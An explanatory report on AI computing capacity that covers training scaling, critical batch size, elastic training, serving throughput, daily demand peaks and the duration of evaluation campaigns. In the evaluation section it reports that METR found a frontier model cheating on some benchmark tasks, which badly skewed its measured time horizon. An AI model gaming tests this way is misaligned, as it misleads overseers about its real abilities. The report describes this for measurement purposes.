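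The loss could be smaller, because a developer would cut its least valuable requests first. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude used at most $640 million of computing in the same six months. Suspending it would increase research computing by up to 11% without directly reducing sales, although some of those users might have become paying customers. But paying customers who face repeated delays may leave and not return when the three weeks end. Some of Anthropic's business customers switched to other models after frequent outages in early 2026.

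Research has no comparable price. Delaying a training run by three weeks may do little harm if the model is one of several experiments, but a lot if a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, who formerly led computing research at RAND's AI center, describes a constant trade-off between building better products and serving users.

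The cheapest source of extra computing is the serving machines that are idle at night, but they add little. If Anthropic's serving demand followed the same daily pattern as DeepSeek's, lending the idle machines to research would add about 7% to its research computing. A project that needs several times its normal share of computing for a few weeks therefore has to take most of the extra from other research.

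## How much faster does training go with extra machines?

Doubling the machines in a training run usually cuts its length by less than half. The machines have to exchange results at every step, which tends to take longer in a larger cluster. A developer can use the extra machines to process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point this barely reduces the number of steps needed. Reinforcement learning makes better use of extra machines, because most of them can work independently.

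### Waiting at every step

In each step of pretraining, the machines split a batch of text. Each machine uses its share to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to improve the model's predictions on that text. The machines then average their gradients, update the model and start the next step together.

If a developer adds machines but keeps the batch size the same, each machine does less arithmetic but exchanges about as much data. Suppose a step takes 2 seconds of arithmetic and then 0.5 seconds of communication. With twice as many machines, a step would take 1.5 seconds instead of 2.5, making the run 1.67 times as fast. With four times as many, it would take 1 second, making the run 2.5 times as fast.

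In practice, communication often slows down as well. In *When Scaling Fails*, Gopalan and Ali (2026) measured how many training examples a cluster processed per second as they added servers.

| Servers | Examples per second | Gain from doubling | Share of ideal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | | 100% |
| 8 | 1,980 | 1.93 times | 97% |
| 16 | 3,600 | 1.82 times | 88% |
| 32 | 5,800 | 1.61 times | 71% |
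| 64 | 8,200 | 1.41 times | 50% |

The losses persisted even where the network had more total bandwidth than the job theoretically needed. Gopalan and Ali attribute them mainly to congestion on particular links and to machines waiting for the slowest one. The 64 servers ran 11% faster when software briefly paused the machines that arrived early to even out arrival times.

The paper doesn't name the chips, models or networks, so its percentages may not apply to other clusters. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs, far more than 64 servers hold, so scaling can still be useful beyond 64 servers.

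Beam's run still had delays of the same kind. At first, collecting statistics from all the GPUs took about 15 seconds, while an average training step took about three, so the company collected them only once every 100 steps. It later packed the statistics into fewer, larger transfers, which cut the collection time to about one second. In another case, a calculation used so much of each chip that the communication software had to wait. Reflection AI replaced it with a version that left room for communication, and each step became 10% shorter.

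### The critical batch size

A developer who adds machines can enlarge the batch instead of splitting the same batch among them. Each machine then does as much arithmetic per step as before, but the run needs fewer steps because a larger batch gives a more accurate gradient. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes how far larger batches can reduce the number of steps.

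A model with one parameter shows the reasoning. Let g be the true slope of the model's error, h the curvature, and σ² the variance of the slope from one training example to the next. A batch of B examples estimates the slope with a variance of σ²/B. If the software changes the parameter by ε times the estimated slope, the expected improvement is

εg² − ½ε²h(g² + σ²/B).

With the best choice of ε, the improvement is

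(g²/2h) / (1 + b/B), where b = σ²/g².

Doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step when B is much smaller than b, because the estimate is mostly noise. It adds very little once B is much larger than b and the estimate is already accurate. With many parameters, vectors and matrices replace the single numbers, but the formula keeps the same form.

Averaged over a whole run, this gives the number of steps and the amount of data that a model needs to reach a given quality:

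steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

data = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

S_min is the fewest steps training can take, with an enormous batch, and E_min is the least data it can use, with a tiny one. At the critical batch size, B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum data. The second formula follows from the first because the data used equals the batch size times the number of steps, and E_min equals B_crit × S_min.

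Suppose a run takes 20 days on 10,000 chips at the critical batch size. If the developer changes the number of chips in proportion to the batch size and the time per step stays constant, the formulas give these results.

| Batch size | Chips | Days | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ × B_crit | 2,500 | 50 | 125,000 |
| ½ × B_crit | 5,000 | 30 | 150,000 |
| B_crit | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| 2 × B_crit | 20,000 | 15 | 300,000 |
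| 4 × B_crit | 40,000 | 12.5 | 500,000 |

Doubling the batch size from B_crit cuts the number of steps by 25% and raises the total computation by 50%. The run would take at least ten days however many chips were added.

Communication losses slow the run further. The doubled run needs 50% more data, so it finishes sooner only if the cluster processes data more than 1.5 times as fast. With a gain of 1.82 times, as in the step from 8 to 16 servers, the run would take 16.5 days instead of 15. With a gain of 1.41 times, as in the step from 32 to 64, it would take 21 days, longer than before the developer added machines.

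### How the critical batch size changes

The 2018 paper predicted that the critical batch size would rise during training. Early on, most examples push the parameters in the same direction, so even a small batch gives a good estimate of the gradient. Later, the directions differ more from example to example, so a good estimate takes a larger batch.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested this on language models with one billion and seven billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, trained each for another two billion tokens with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the result. This size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models.

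They then trained a one-billion-parameter model with a small batch size, which they doubled twice during training. The model needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and ended slightly better. A developer that expects extra machines for only part of a run should therefore avoid using them at the very start, when a large batch wastes the most data.

The 2018 paper also proposed estimating the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, a common version of that estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude, so a developer who relied on it might use far fewer machines than the run could support.

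Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Ten times as much data therefore allows a batch about three times as large. A developer that knows in advance it will have many machines for a short time can train a smaller model on more data. In their large-batch tests, a 266-million-parameter model got better results for its time and computation than a 610-million-parameter model trained on less data per parameter.

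Bergsma and colleagues found that the 2018 formulas fitted their results fairly well except at very small batch sizes. In practice, batches can be too small as well as too large, but the formulas imply that the smallest possible batch always needs the least data. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a newer formula with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. Under this formula, the best batch size rises with the amount of data.

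A bigger problem for the old formulas is that many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, constant for most of a run. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that under this schedule small batches needed less data at first, but larger batches needed less later on. Reaching each level of quality also required a minimum batch size. Both the minimum and the best size rose as the model improved. The formulas can therefore overstate how much extra data a large batch needs late in training.

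Beam's run used about 50 million tokens per step. Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 25 million tokens for Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens of training data. Bergsma and colleagues quote a formula for the batch size at which training needs 20% more data than the minimum. For Beam it gives about 44 million tokens, which implies a critical batch size of about 220 million under the 2018 formulas. Doubling Beam's batch and its GPUs would then have cut the number of steps by about 41% and raised total computation by 18%. This is a rough estimate, because the quoted formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters.

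### Changing the size of a running job

Training software splits a large model and its running averages of past gradients across a fixed set of chips. To change the number of chips, it normally has to save everything, split it again and restart.

Beam lost about 44 minutes of full-speed work per restart, which hardly matters if a developer borrows machines for two weeks. But if a developer running a job on 10,000 chips borrows another 2,000 for eight hours every night, each loan adds 16,000 chip-hours, and the two restarts, one at each end of the loan, waste about as many.

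Elastic training avoids most of this lost time by letting a job change size without a full restart. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data center. When part of a group failed, training continued on the remaining chips after a delay of tens of seconds, instead of ten minutes or more. Throughput stayed at about 97% of normal while the failed part recovered. At that rate, an hour-long repair would set training back by less than two minutes.

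The TPUs spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to changing the layout and half to rare cases in which elasticity failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 97% on a similar measure for the earlier Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on a smaller scale. Elastic training therefore didn't remove all the extra time lost on a larger system.

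If a job could also grow this quickly, borrowing machines overnight would become worthwhile. Two changes of 30 seconds each would lose fewer than 200 chip-hours, while 2,000 borrowed chips would add 16,000. But Google describes restoring chips that the job already had. Growing beyond the original number would also require a larger batch or a finer split of the same batch. *ElasWave* (2025) proposes a system that handles both failures and deliberate changes in the number of machines. The system adjusts how the data and the model are divided, and controls the random numbers used in training, so that the model develops as it would have without the change.

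Even short pauses add up when failures are frequent. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one would fail every 13 seconds, before the cluster had finished adjusting to the previous failure.

| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| One group, not elastic | 72% | 18% |
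| One group, elastic | 88% | 40% |
| 16 separate groups, elastic | 99% | 86% |

Each group in the last row trains its own copy of the model, as in Meta's test with 12 groups of GPUs. A central program regularly combines parts of the copies from whichever groups are ready, so a failed or slow group doesn't hold up the others. In real training on thousands of chips, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained the usual way.

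The assumed failure rate of 2.7 failures per 1,000 chips per day is high compared with 0.8 in Beam's run and 0.3 in Meta's later one. The method may be more useful for combining machines in different places, because the groups exchange less data than in ordinary training. But adding groups increases the amount of data processed at the same time, much as a larger batch does, so here too each extra group probably helps less than the last.

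After some failures the job doesn't need to shrink, because the chips still work. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. The system in the paper keeps the model in memory when the training program crashes, and has a second program ready to take over. On up to 72 GPUs, it recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best alternatives tested. Failures that require repairing or replacing hardware still need another method.

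### Reinforcement learning on separate machines

In reinforcement learning, one group of machines can generate rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks, while another trains the model on the results. Rollouts don't depend on each other, so the machines that generate them don't have to finish together or share a fast network across the whole cluster.

Reflection AI ran a four-week campaign of this kind on about 10,500 GPUs after pretraining Beam. In the largest configuration, 1,920 GPUs trained the model and 8,576 generated rollouts. The ratio of inference to training GPUs ranged from 3.9:1 to 5.4:1. The company also switched the training GPUs between five layouts without losing the model's training state.

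The company reports over 100 million rollouts for the campaign. Elsewhere it counts more than 80 million in the main jobs and reaches 100 million by adding preliminary tests and a later training stage. With either count, each rollout averaged about four or five GPU-minutes, including time on the GPUs that trained the model.

Waiting for every rollout to finish would have been very slow. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but around 2% took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. The company let training continue while some rollouts were still running. After every step, it sent the updated parameters to the inference machines in about 12 seconds, and unfinished rollouts continued with the new parameters.

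This independence also made failures less disruptive than in pretraining. Software could usually replace a failed inference machine while the rest kept working. Only about 16% of failures affected the training machines and forced the whole job to restart. Some rollouts still had to start over. In one case, a batch lost about 7% of its rollout groups because of a fault in several racks.

The rollouts also needed sandboxes, which are isolated computers where the model can run programs. Reflection AI spread these across more than 20 clusters in four regions. The GPUs were in standard racks with fast connections, so the campaign isn't evidence that scattered GPUs would have worked as well.

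Adding inference GPUs speeds up the campaign only while the training GPUs are waiting for rollouts. After that, finished rollouts pile up, and the model has changed more by the time training uses them. Tokens were already five model versions old on average, and Reflection AI started fewer new rollouts when generation got too far ahead. At a ratio of 4.5 inference GPUs to each training GPU, a developer that borrowed 2,200 GPUs would need about 400 for training. The best ratio also depends on the tasks, since longer rollouts need more inference for each training step.

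Extra machines let a developer run more rollouts at once, but a six-hour rollout still takes six hours. They help most when there are many tasks to attempt and the campaign is much longer than any single attempt.

### Why developers make runs longer

A developer can also do more work by running the same machines for longer. This avoids the extra communication and oversized batches that come with a larger cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

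The critical batch size is another reason for longer runs. If it rises with the square root of the amount of data, training on 100 times as much data allows a batch ten times as large but still takes ten times as many steps. The run takes ten times as long unless each step gets faster.

Long runs have a cost too, because chips and training methods keep improving. A developer that starts later can use better ones, but has less time before its planned release. Let L be the length of the run in years and r the yearly rate of improvement. For a fixed release date, the effective amount of training is proportional to

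L × e^(−rL),

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys rises 1.35-fold. Then r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

This matches Epoch AI's own estimate, which ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. In December 2026, its central forecast was still that the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress would lower the limit, to 5.7 months if methods improved sixfold a year.

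A run of a few weeks loses little by starting earlier. Starting a three-week run three weeks earlier, and so extending it to six weeks, would yield about 1.85 times as much effective training by the same release date on the same machines. Doubling the machines at the critical batch size would speed up training by only a third, even if each step took no longer.

Once longer runs stop being worthwhile, developers will need more chips to keep increasing training computation at the same pace. They could build clusters faster or split a run across several. Epoch AI also thinks that, with some engineering work, developers can add chips partway through a run, which would let them start before the whole cluster is ready.

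## How much can a fleet of machines serve at its peak and around the clock?

A fleet's serving capacity depends on its chips, the length of the requests, and the speed users expect. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips could generate 40 times as many tokens for short requests as for very long ones. Demand rises and falls over the day, so a service with enough machines for its busiest hour leaves many of them idle at night unless it can shift some of the work.

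### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results in its KV cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

During prefill, the chips can use each parameter they read from memory for thousands of tokens, so the limit is usually how fast they can do arithmetic. During decode, they have to read the parameters again for every new token, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read stored data.

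*DynamoLLM* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that requests with long prompts were sensitive to the GPU's clock speed, while those with short prompts and long answers lost little performance at a lower clock speed. A brief rise in clock speed therefore helps prompt processing more than answer generation. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined 6.12 billion requests to one inference platform and found that the wait for the first token grew mainly with the length of the prompt, and the total time with the length of the answer.

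### A model of one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. The estimate's standard request has an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. For each stage, Epoch AI calculates how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take, then uses the longer time because the chips can do both at once.

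Reading one prompt (prefill) takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for the parameters alone (8,000 tokens × 32 billion parameters × 2). At the rack's peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, that takes 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond, so prefill for n simultaneous requests takes about n milliseconds.

For decode, a rack with about 100 requests or more has to read nearly all of the trillion parameters at every step, because different requests use different ones. At four bits each they occupy 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds, whether it is serving 100 requests or 500. Each request also has its own KV cache of about 280 megabytes, which adds 0.0005 milliseconds. Over 1,000 steps, moving data takes 868 + 0.5n milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.5n. (Epoch AI gives 0.3n in one place but uses 0.5n in its final formula.)

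The rack can use its idle arithmetic units during decode to start reading the next group of prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. The time to serve a whole group is then the larger of the two totals:

time ≈ max(1.5n, 869 + 0.5n) milliseconds.

The totals are equal at about 870 requests. Below that number, each added request takes little extra time, because all the requests share the reading of the parameters. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 requests and 667,000 with 870. Beyond 870, arithmetic is the limit and total output stops rising, so doubling the number of requests would halve each user's speed.

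Epoch AI's full estimate also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. This multiplies total throughput by 1.6 to 2, but only while memory bandwidth is the limit.

### From theory to measured speeds

Real systems also lose time to communication and imperfect software. Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, from InferenceX, a public collection of serving tests. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate for the rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Arithmetic efficiency explains nearly all of the drop, since 65% of 640,000 is 416,000.

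The theoretical model overestimated the measured runs by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The largest runs also used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. NVIDIA's page of test results, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, offers some support for it, listing 486,141 tokens a second for 72 GB200 chips running DeepSeek R1, another very large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The test used different prompts, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

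Putting the fitted efficiencies into the simple formula, without speculative decoding, shows how speed for each user trades off against total output.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 4,500 | 65 | 292,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 391,000 |

Arithmetic becomes the limit at about 4,500 requests instead of 870, because the chips fall further short of their rated bandwidth than of their rated arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes that users will accept no less than 35 tokens a second, which corresponds to about 10,000 requests here. A provider that promised 105 tokens a second would get less than a third as much output from the same rack.

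This trade-off gives a serving fleet some burst capacity. If a provider normally runs 4,500 requests at once on each rack, it can raise that to 10,000 and get 22% more output. Everyone's answers slow down by almost half, so the provider can keep this up only as long as users tolerate the slower speed.

### The same chips, different workloads

Epoch AI applied the model to all the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. It assumed 48,000 racks with about 3.4 million chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power by FLOP/s.

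| Prompt and answer (tokens) | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

The last column, which includes prompts, falls much less than the middle one. Most of the 40-fold drop in output comes from reading 16 times as much text for each answer. The rest comes mainly from attention, which takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. A tokens-per-second figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether prompts are included. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, users sent 14 tokens for every one they received.

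Throughput depends as much on the model. In NVIDIA's results, the same 72 GB200 chips generated 879,542 tokens a second with gpt-oss 120B, a fairly small OpenAI model, and 15,462 with Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and its test included long documents.

Long requests can take less computation than Epoch AI's table suggests. The table is calculated as if every prompt were new, but in a long conversation or coding session, most of the text is the same as in the previous request. If the KV cache for that text is still in memory, the chips don't have to process it again. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either almost none of their prompt or almost all of it, and 99% of the reuse came within 15 minutes.

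However, the cache takes up memory. By Epoch AI's figures, a 128,000-token conversation occupies about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack can hold about 2,900 conversations of that length, compared with 46,000 conversations of 8,000 tokens. When the chips' own memory runs short, providers move part of the cache to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives, according to SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind InferenceX.

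### Growth in agentic capacity

Chips have improved more at serving long tasks than in peak speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by a year later. Their total capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task with many steps, grew 4.6 times, while their total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times.

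The larger figure comes from an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once, described in a Russian article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the result depends heavily on memory size and speed and on the links between chips. By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, a previous-generation Nvidia chip with extra memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, accounted for about 73% of the world's agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak speed.

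The 90% range for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1 times, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies bought. The index also assumes good software, but when Epoch AI checked it against real results for the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. The growth figure still holds if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but it is too high if software for the newest chips is less mature than software for older ones.

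Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually fall toward 3.3 times a year. The next chip generation is also expected to bring a smaller jump, about 2.2 times over the GB300.

### Daily peaks

People use AI services mostly while they are awake and at work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) shows that requests are lowest around 6 to 8 a.m., peak around 3 to 4 p.m. and stay fairly high in the evening. Nixon and colleagues found a similar daily cycle throughout the year they studied, with less traffic on weekends.

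How far the peak rises above the average depends on what people use the service for. Stojkovic and colleagues measured a week of traffic on two Microsoft services, one for conversation and one for coding. For conversation, the peak load was 1.7 times the average and 3.3 times the lowest level. For coding, it was 2.8 times the average and 34.6 times the lowest level, because programmers mostly stopped at night and on weekends. With just enough machines to serve its peak, the conversation service would use 59% of its capacity on average, and the coding service 36%. Coding agents that work overnight may have made the load more even since then.

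DeepSeek's peak looks much lower, at 1.2 times its average, but DeepSeek uses all its machines at busy times, so the ratio doesn't measure how high demand would have gone with more machines.

Daily peaks are fairly easy to predict. *WarmServe* (2025) describes a simple method that uses the peaks from previous days and recent minutes. The method predicted the highest load in each five-minute period with an average accuracy of 92.7%. A provider can therefore prepare machines before it needs them. This matters because loading a large model takes about ten minutes if a copy is stored in the same region, and about two hours if it has to come from another (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, 2025).

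Surges of a few seconds are harder to predict, but a provider can handle them by making users wait slightly longer. On overloaded machines in Nixon and colleagues' data, the time to the first token rose sharply, especially for long prompts, while the writing speed hardly changed. Busy periods also wasted memory, because the platform balanced the load by spreading one user's requests over many machines, several of which then stored the same text.

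### A peak twice the average

Suppose a service needs 50 racks on average and 100 at its busiest, with this daily pattern.

| Part of the day | Racks in use | Racks idle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 busiest hours | 100 | 0 |
| 12 ordinary hours | 50 | 50 |
| 8 quietest hours | 25 | 75 |

With 100 racks, the provider has 2,400 rack-hours a day, of which its customers use 1,200. At 400,000 tokens a second per rack, the fleet could generate about 3.5 trillion tokens a day, but it generates half that. The racks can run at about their peak rate all day, so estimating the fleet's capacity from the tokens it served in a month would give about half the true figure.

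The provider could lend the idle racks to research overnight, and it could also reduce the peak. Suppose that a fifth of the work at every hour can wait until the next day, such as summarizing a company's documents. If the provider keeps those jobs out of the busiest hours, it needs only 80 racks at the peak. The delayed jobs take 240 rack-hours, and the 80 racks have 960 free at other times. The provider can then give up 20 racks, which raises average use from 50% to 62.5%, or keep all 100 and take on 25% more customers.

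### How providers spread the load

Jaiswal and colleagues report that Microsoft's services divide their work into interactive requests, which need a response within seconds to a minute, and batch jobs, which have deadlines of hours. Batch work stayed steady through the week, while interactive work followed a daily cycle. Microsoft rented spare machines to outside customers at a lower price and could take them back in about a minute. At times these rentals took up a quarter of the machines in a region.

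Separate groups of machines for interactive and batch work would leave the interactive group underused at night. One proposed alternative is a shared pool that sends batch jobs to whichever machines have few interactive requests and uses forecasts to decide how many copies of each model to run. In a simulation with real Microsoft traffic, this design used up to 25% fewer GPU-hours and still met the response-time targets. The savings depend on how much of the work can wait, so a service that handled only live conversations would save less.

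Providers that sell directly to the public have to persuade customers to move their own work. Many tightened their limits in early 2026, as people began to use agents that consume far more tokens than ordinary chat. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. Anthropic's Claude API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8, which means almost 23 hours of outages, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that large cloud companies usually achieve.

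In late March Anthropic changed its session limits, which cap how much a subscriber can use in one stretch, and temporarily doubled the usage allowed outside busy hours. Epoch AI also noted that the company had reduced quotas at peak times. In the 100-rack example, doubling use in the eight quietest hours would occupy 25 more racks, all otherwise idle. But extra use at night relieves the afternoon peak only if customers move afternoon work to the night. Lower quotas at peak times reduce the peak directly but risk annoying the people who most need the service.

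OpenAI changed its pricing plans for Codex, its coding agent, in early April. It adjusted the cheaper Plus plan to favor many short sessions spread over the week instead of a few intensive ones, and introduced a $100 plan for longer sessions. Business customers began paying by the token instead of the message, so a long task now costs more than a short one. Charging by the token discourages heavy use at any hour, so it lowers the average load as well as the peak.

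Other companies made similar changes. GitHub introduced limits on its Copilot coding assistant, and users who reach them must wait or switch to another model. The coding tool Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas, and sold extra use at a higher price.

### Per-minute limits and weekly allowances

A per-minute limit caps a customer's burst rate, while a weekly allowance caps total use and therefore the rate the customer can sustain. Suppose a customer may use up to 100,000 output tokens a minute and 50 million a week. At full speed, the allowance lasts 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Over the whole week, the customer can average about 5% of the per-minute limit.

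The provider needs both because a weekly allowance doesn't control when people use it. If 10,000 such customers spread their work evenly, they would need just over two racks that each handle 400,000 tokens a second. If they all worked at full speed at once, they would need 42. Real demand falls somewhere in between, so the provider has to guess how many racks it needs.

Stricter limits at busy times reduce the uncertainty without lowering anyone's weekly total. If the provider halved the per-minute limit during the afternoon, its maximum need at that time would fall to 21 racks. Customers could still use their full 50 million tokens every week by working for longer or running some of their jobs at night.

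## How long does a large evaluation campaign take?

An evaluation measures a model's abilities by having it attempt a set of tasks. Many evaluations now test agents, which run programs and read the results as they go. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers usually run each task several times. The number of tokens in a campaign is therefore

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt.

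The programs that an agent runs can also need a lot of computing. Anthropic had its Claude models design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, and gave them up to 12,500 H100 GPU-hours in a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Using the full allowance would take an average of about 260 chips for the design software, in addition to the chips running Claude.

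### Four limits on speed

A campaign takes at least as long as the largest of these four times:

- the total number of tokens divided by the rate at which the machines generate them
- the longest single attempt
- the total time that attempts occupy test environments, divided by the number of environments
- the time it takes to grade the attempts and have people check the results.

The test environments are sandboxes like those in Beam's reinforcement learning, and each attempt needs its own.

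Suppose a developer runs 500 tasks eight times each, for a total of 4,000 attempts. In each attempt, the model generates a million tokens at 35 tokens a second, which adds up to 4 billion tokens across all attempts. The developer has 200 test environments and one rack that can generate 400,000 tokens a second. Software flags 5% of the attempts, and three people spend half an hour checking each flagged attempt.

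| Limit | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 billion ÷ 400,000 a second | 2.8 hours |
| Longest attempt | 1 million ÷ 35 a second | 7.9 hours |
| Test environments | 4,000 attempts × 7.9 hours ÷ 200 | 6.6 days |
| Human review | 200 attempts × 0.5 hours ÷ 3 people | 33 hours each, or about four working days |

The campaign takes at least 6.6 days because the developer has only enough environments to run the attempts in 20 rounds. Each round uses only 7,000 tokens a second, less than 2% of what the rack can generate, so a second rack wouldn't save any time. With 4,000 environments, the developer could run every attempt at once on the same rack and finish the computing in 7.9 hours.

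A developer that controls the rack can also speed up each attempt to about 120 tokens a second with 200 short requests. At that speed, an attempt would take 2.3 hours, and the 200 environments would finish in under two days.

Long contexts reduce the rack's output. If output fell 40-fold, as Epoch AI estimates for prompts of 128,000 tokens, the rack would generate 10,000 tokens a second and need 4.6 days for the 4 billion tokens. It could then supply only about 285 environments at 35 tokens a second, so adding more than that would not shorten the campaign. Reusing stored results for text the model has already processed would recover part of the lost output.

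Real attempts vary in length, so some environments are idle at the end. If no environment sits idle while attempts are waiting, the last attempt starts within 6.6 days. The computing therefore takes at most 6.6 days plus the length of the longest attempt. Starting with the tasks that usually take longest shortens the idle period.

### Why a day of computing can take two weeks

The four times overlap only if people can grade early attempts while later ones are still running; otherwise they add up. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, describes how this works there in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human expert work, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

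METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory these take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first connect to the model and choose software for running it as an agent. They often have to restart runs because the equipment fails or a task needs fixing. Afterward they check whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review runs in which it may have cheated. Even unlimited computing would therefore save METR only about a day, plus any time spent waiting for repeated runs.

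The review can greatly change the result. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

A developer short of time can often save more by cutting attempts than by cutting tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task the model always solves adds no information. If the model solves the mixed tasks half the time, the standard error of its average score on 500 tasks split this way is 2.2 percentage points with one attempt per task and 1.9 with eight.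 In the worked example, one attempt per task would take about a day instead of 6.6 days.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. The extra attempts are much more valuable when the goal is to get a precise score on those particular tasks or to find abilities that show up only once in many attempts.

### Running thousands of test environments

Reflection AI ran Beam's test environments on more than 20 clusters because the control software of a single cluster couldn't create environments fast enough. A central gateway sends each request to a cluster with room for it. The company assigns evaluations and training to different sets of clusters, which helps keep one from crowding out the other.

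Starting an environment takes time because the machine has to fetch an operating system, tools and the files for the task. Reflection AI keeps common files on the machines in advance and fetches many others only when a program asks for them. Its gateway also tends to send repeated attempts at a task to the same clusters, which may already have the files.

Failures waste more time as attempts get longer. In Beam's reinforcement learning, an attempt interrupted by a failed inference machine started again from the original prompt. If such a failure interrupted an attempt once every 100 hours on average, an attempt that needs 7.9 hours would take an average of 8.3, including restarts. One that needs a week would take about 18 days, because most tries would fail before the end. Campaigns with very long attempts therefore need a way to save an agent's progress and its environment.

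### How faults change scores

Runs lost to faults can make up a large share of a campaign. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make programs run faster, needed 768 scored runs to test eight agents three times on each of 32 tasks. Another 215 runs failed because the service running the model failed, and 134 more failed or stopped because of other problems with the equipment or the grading. These 349 lost runs were about 30% of all runs.

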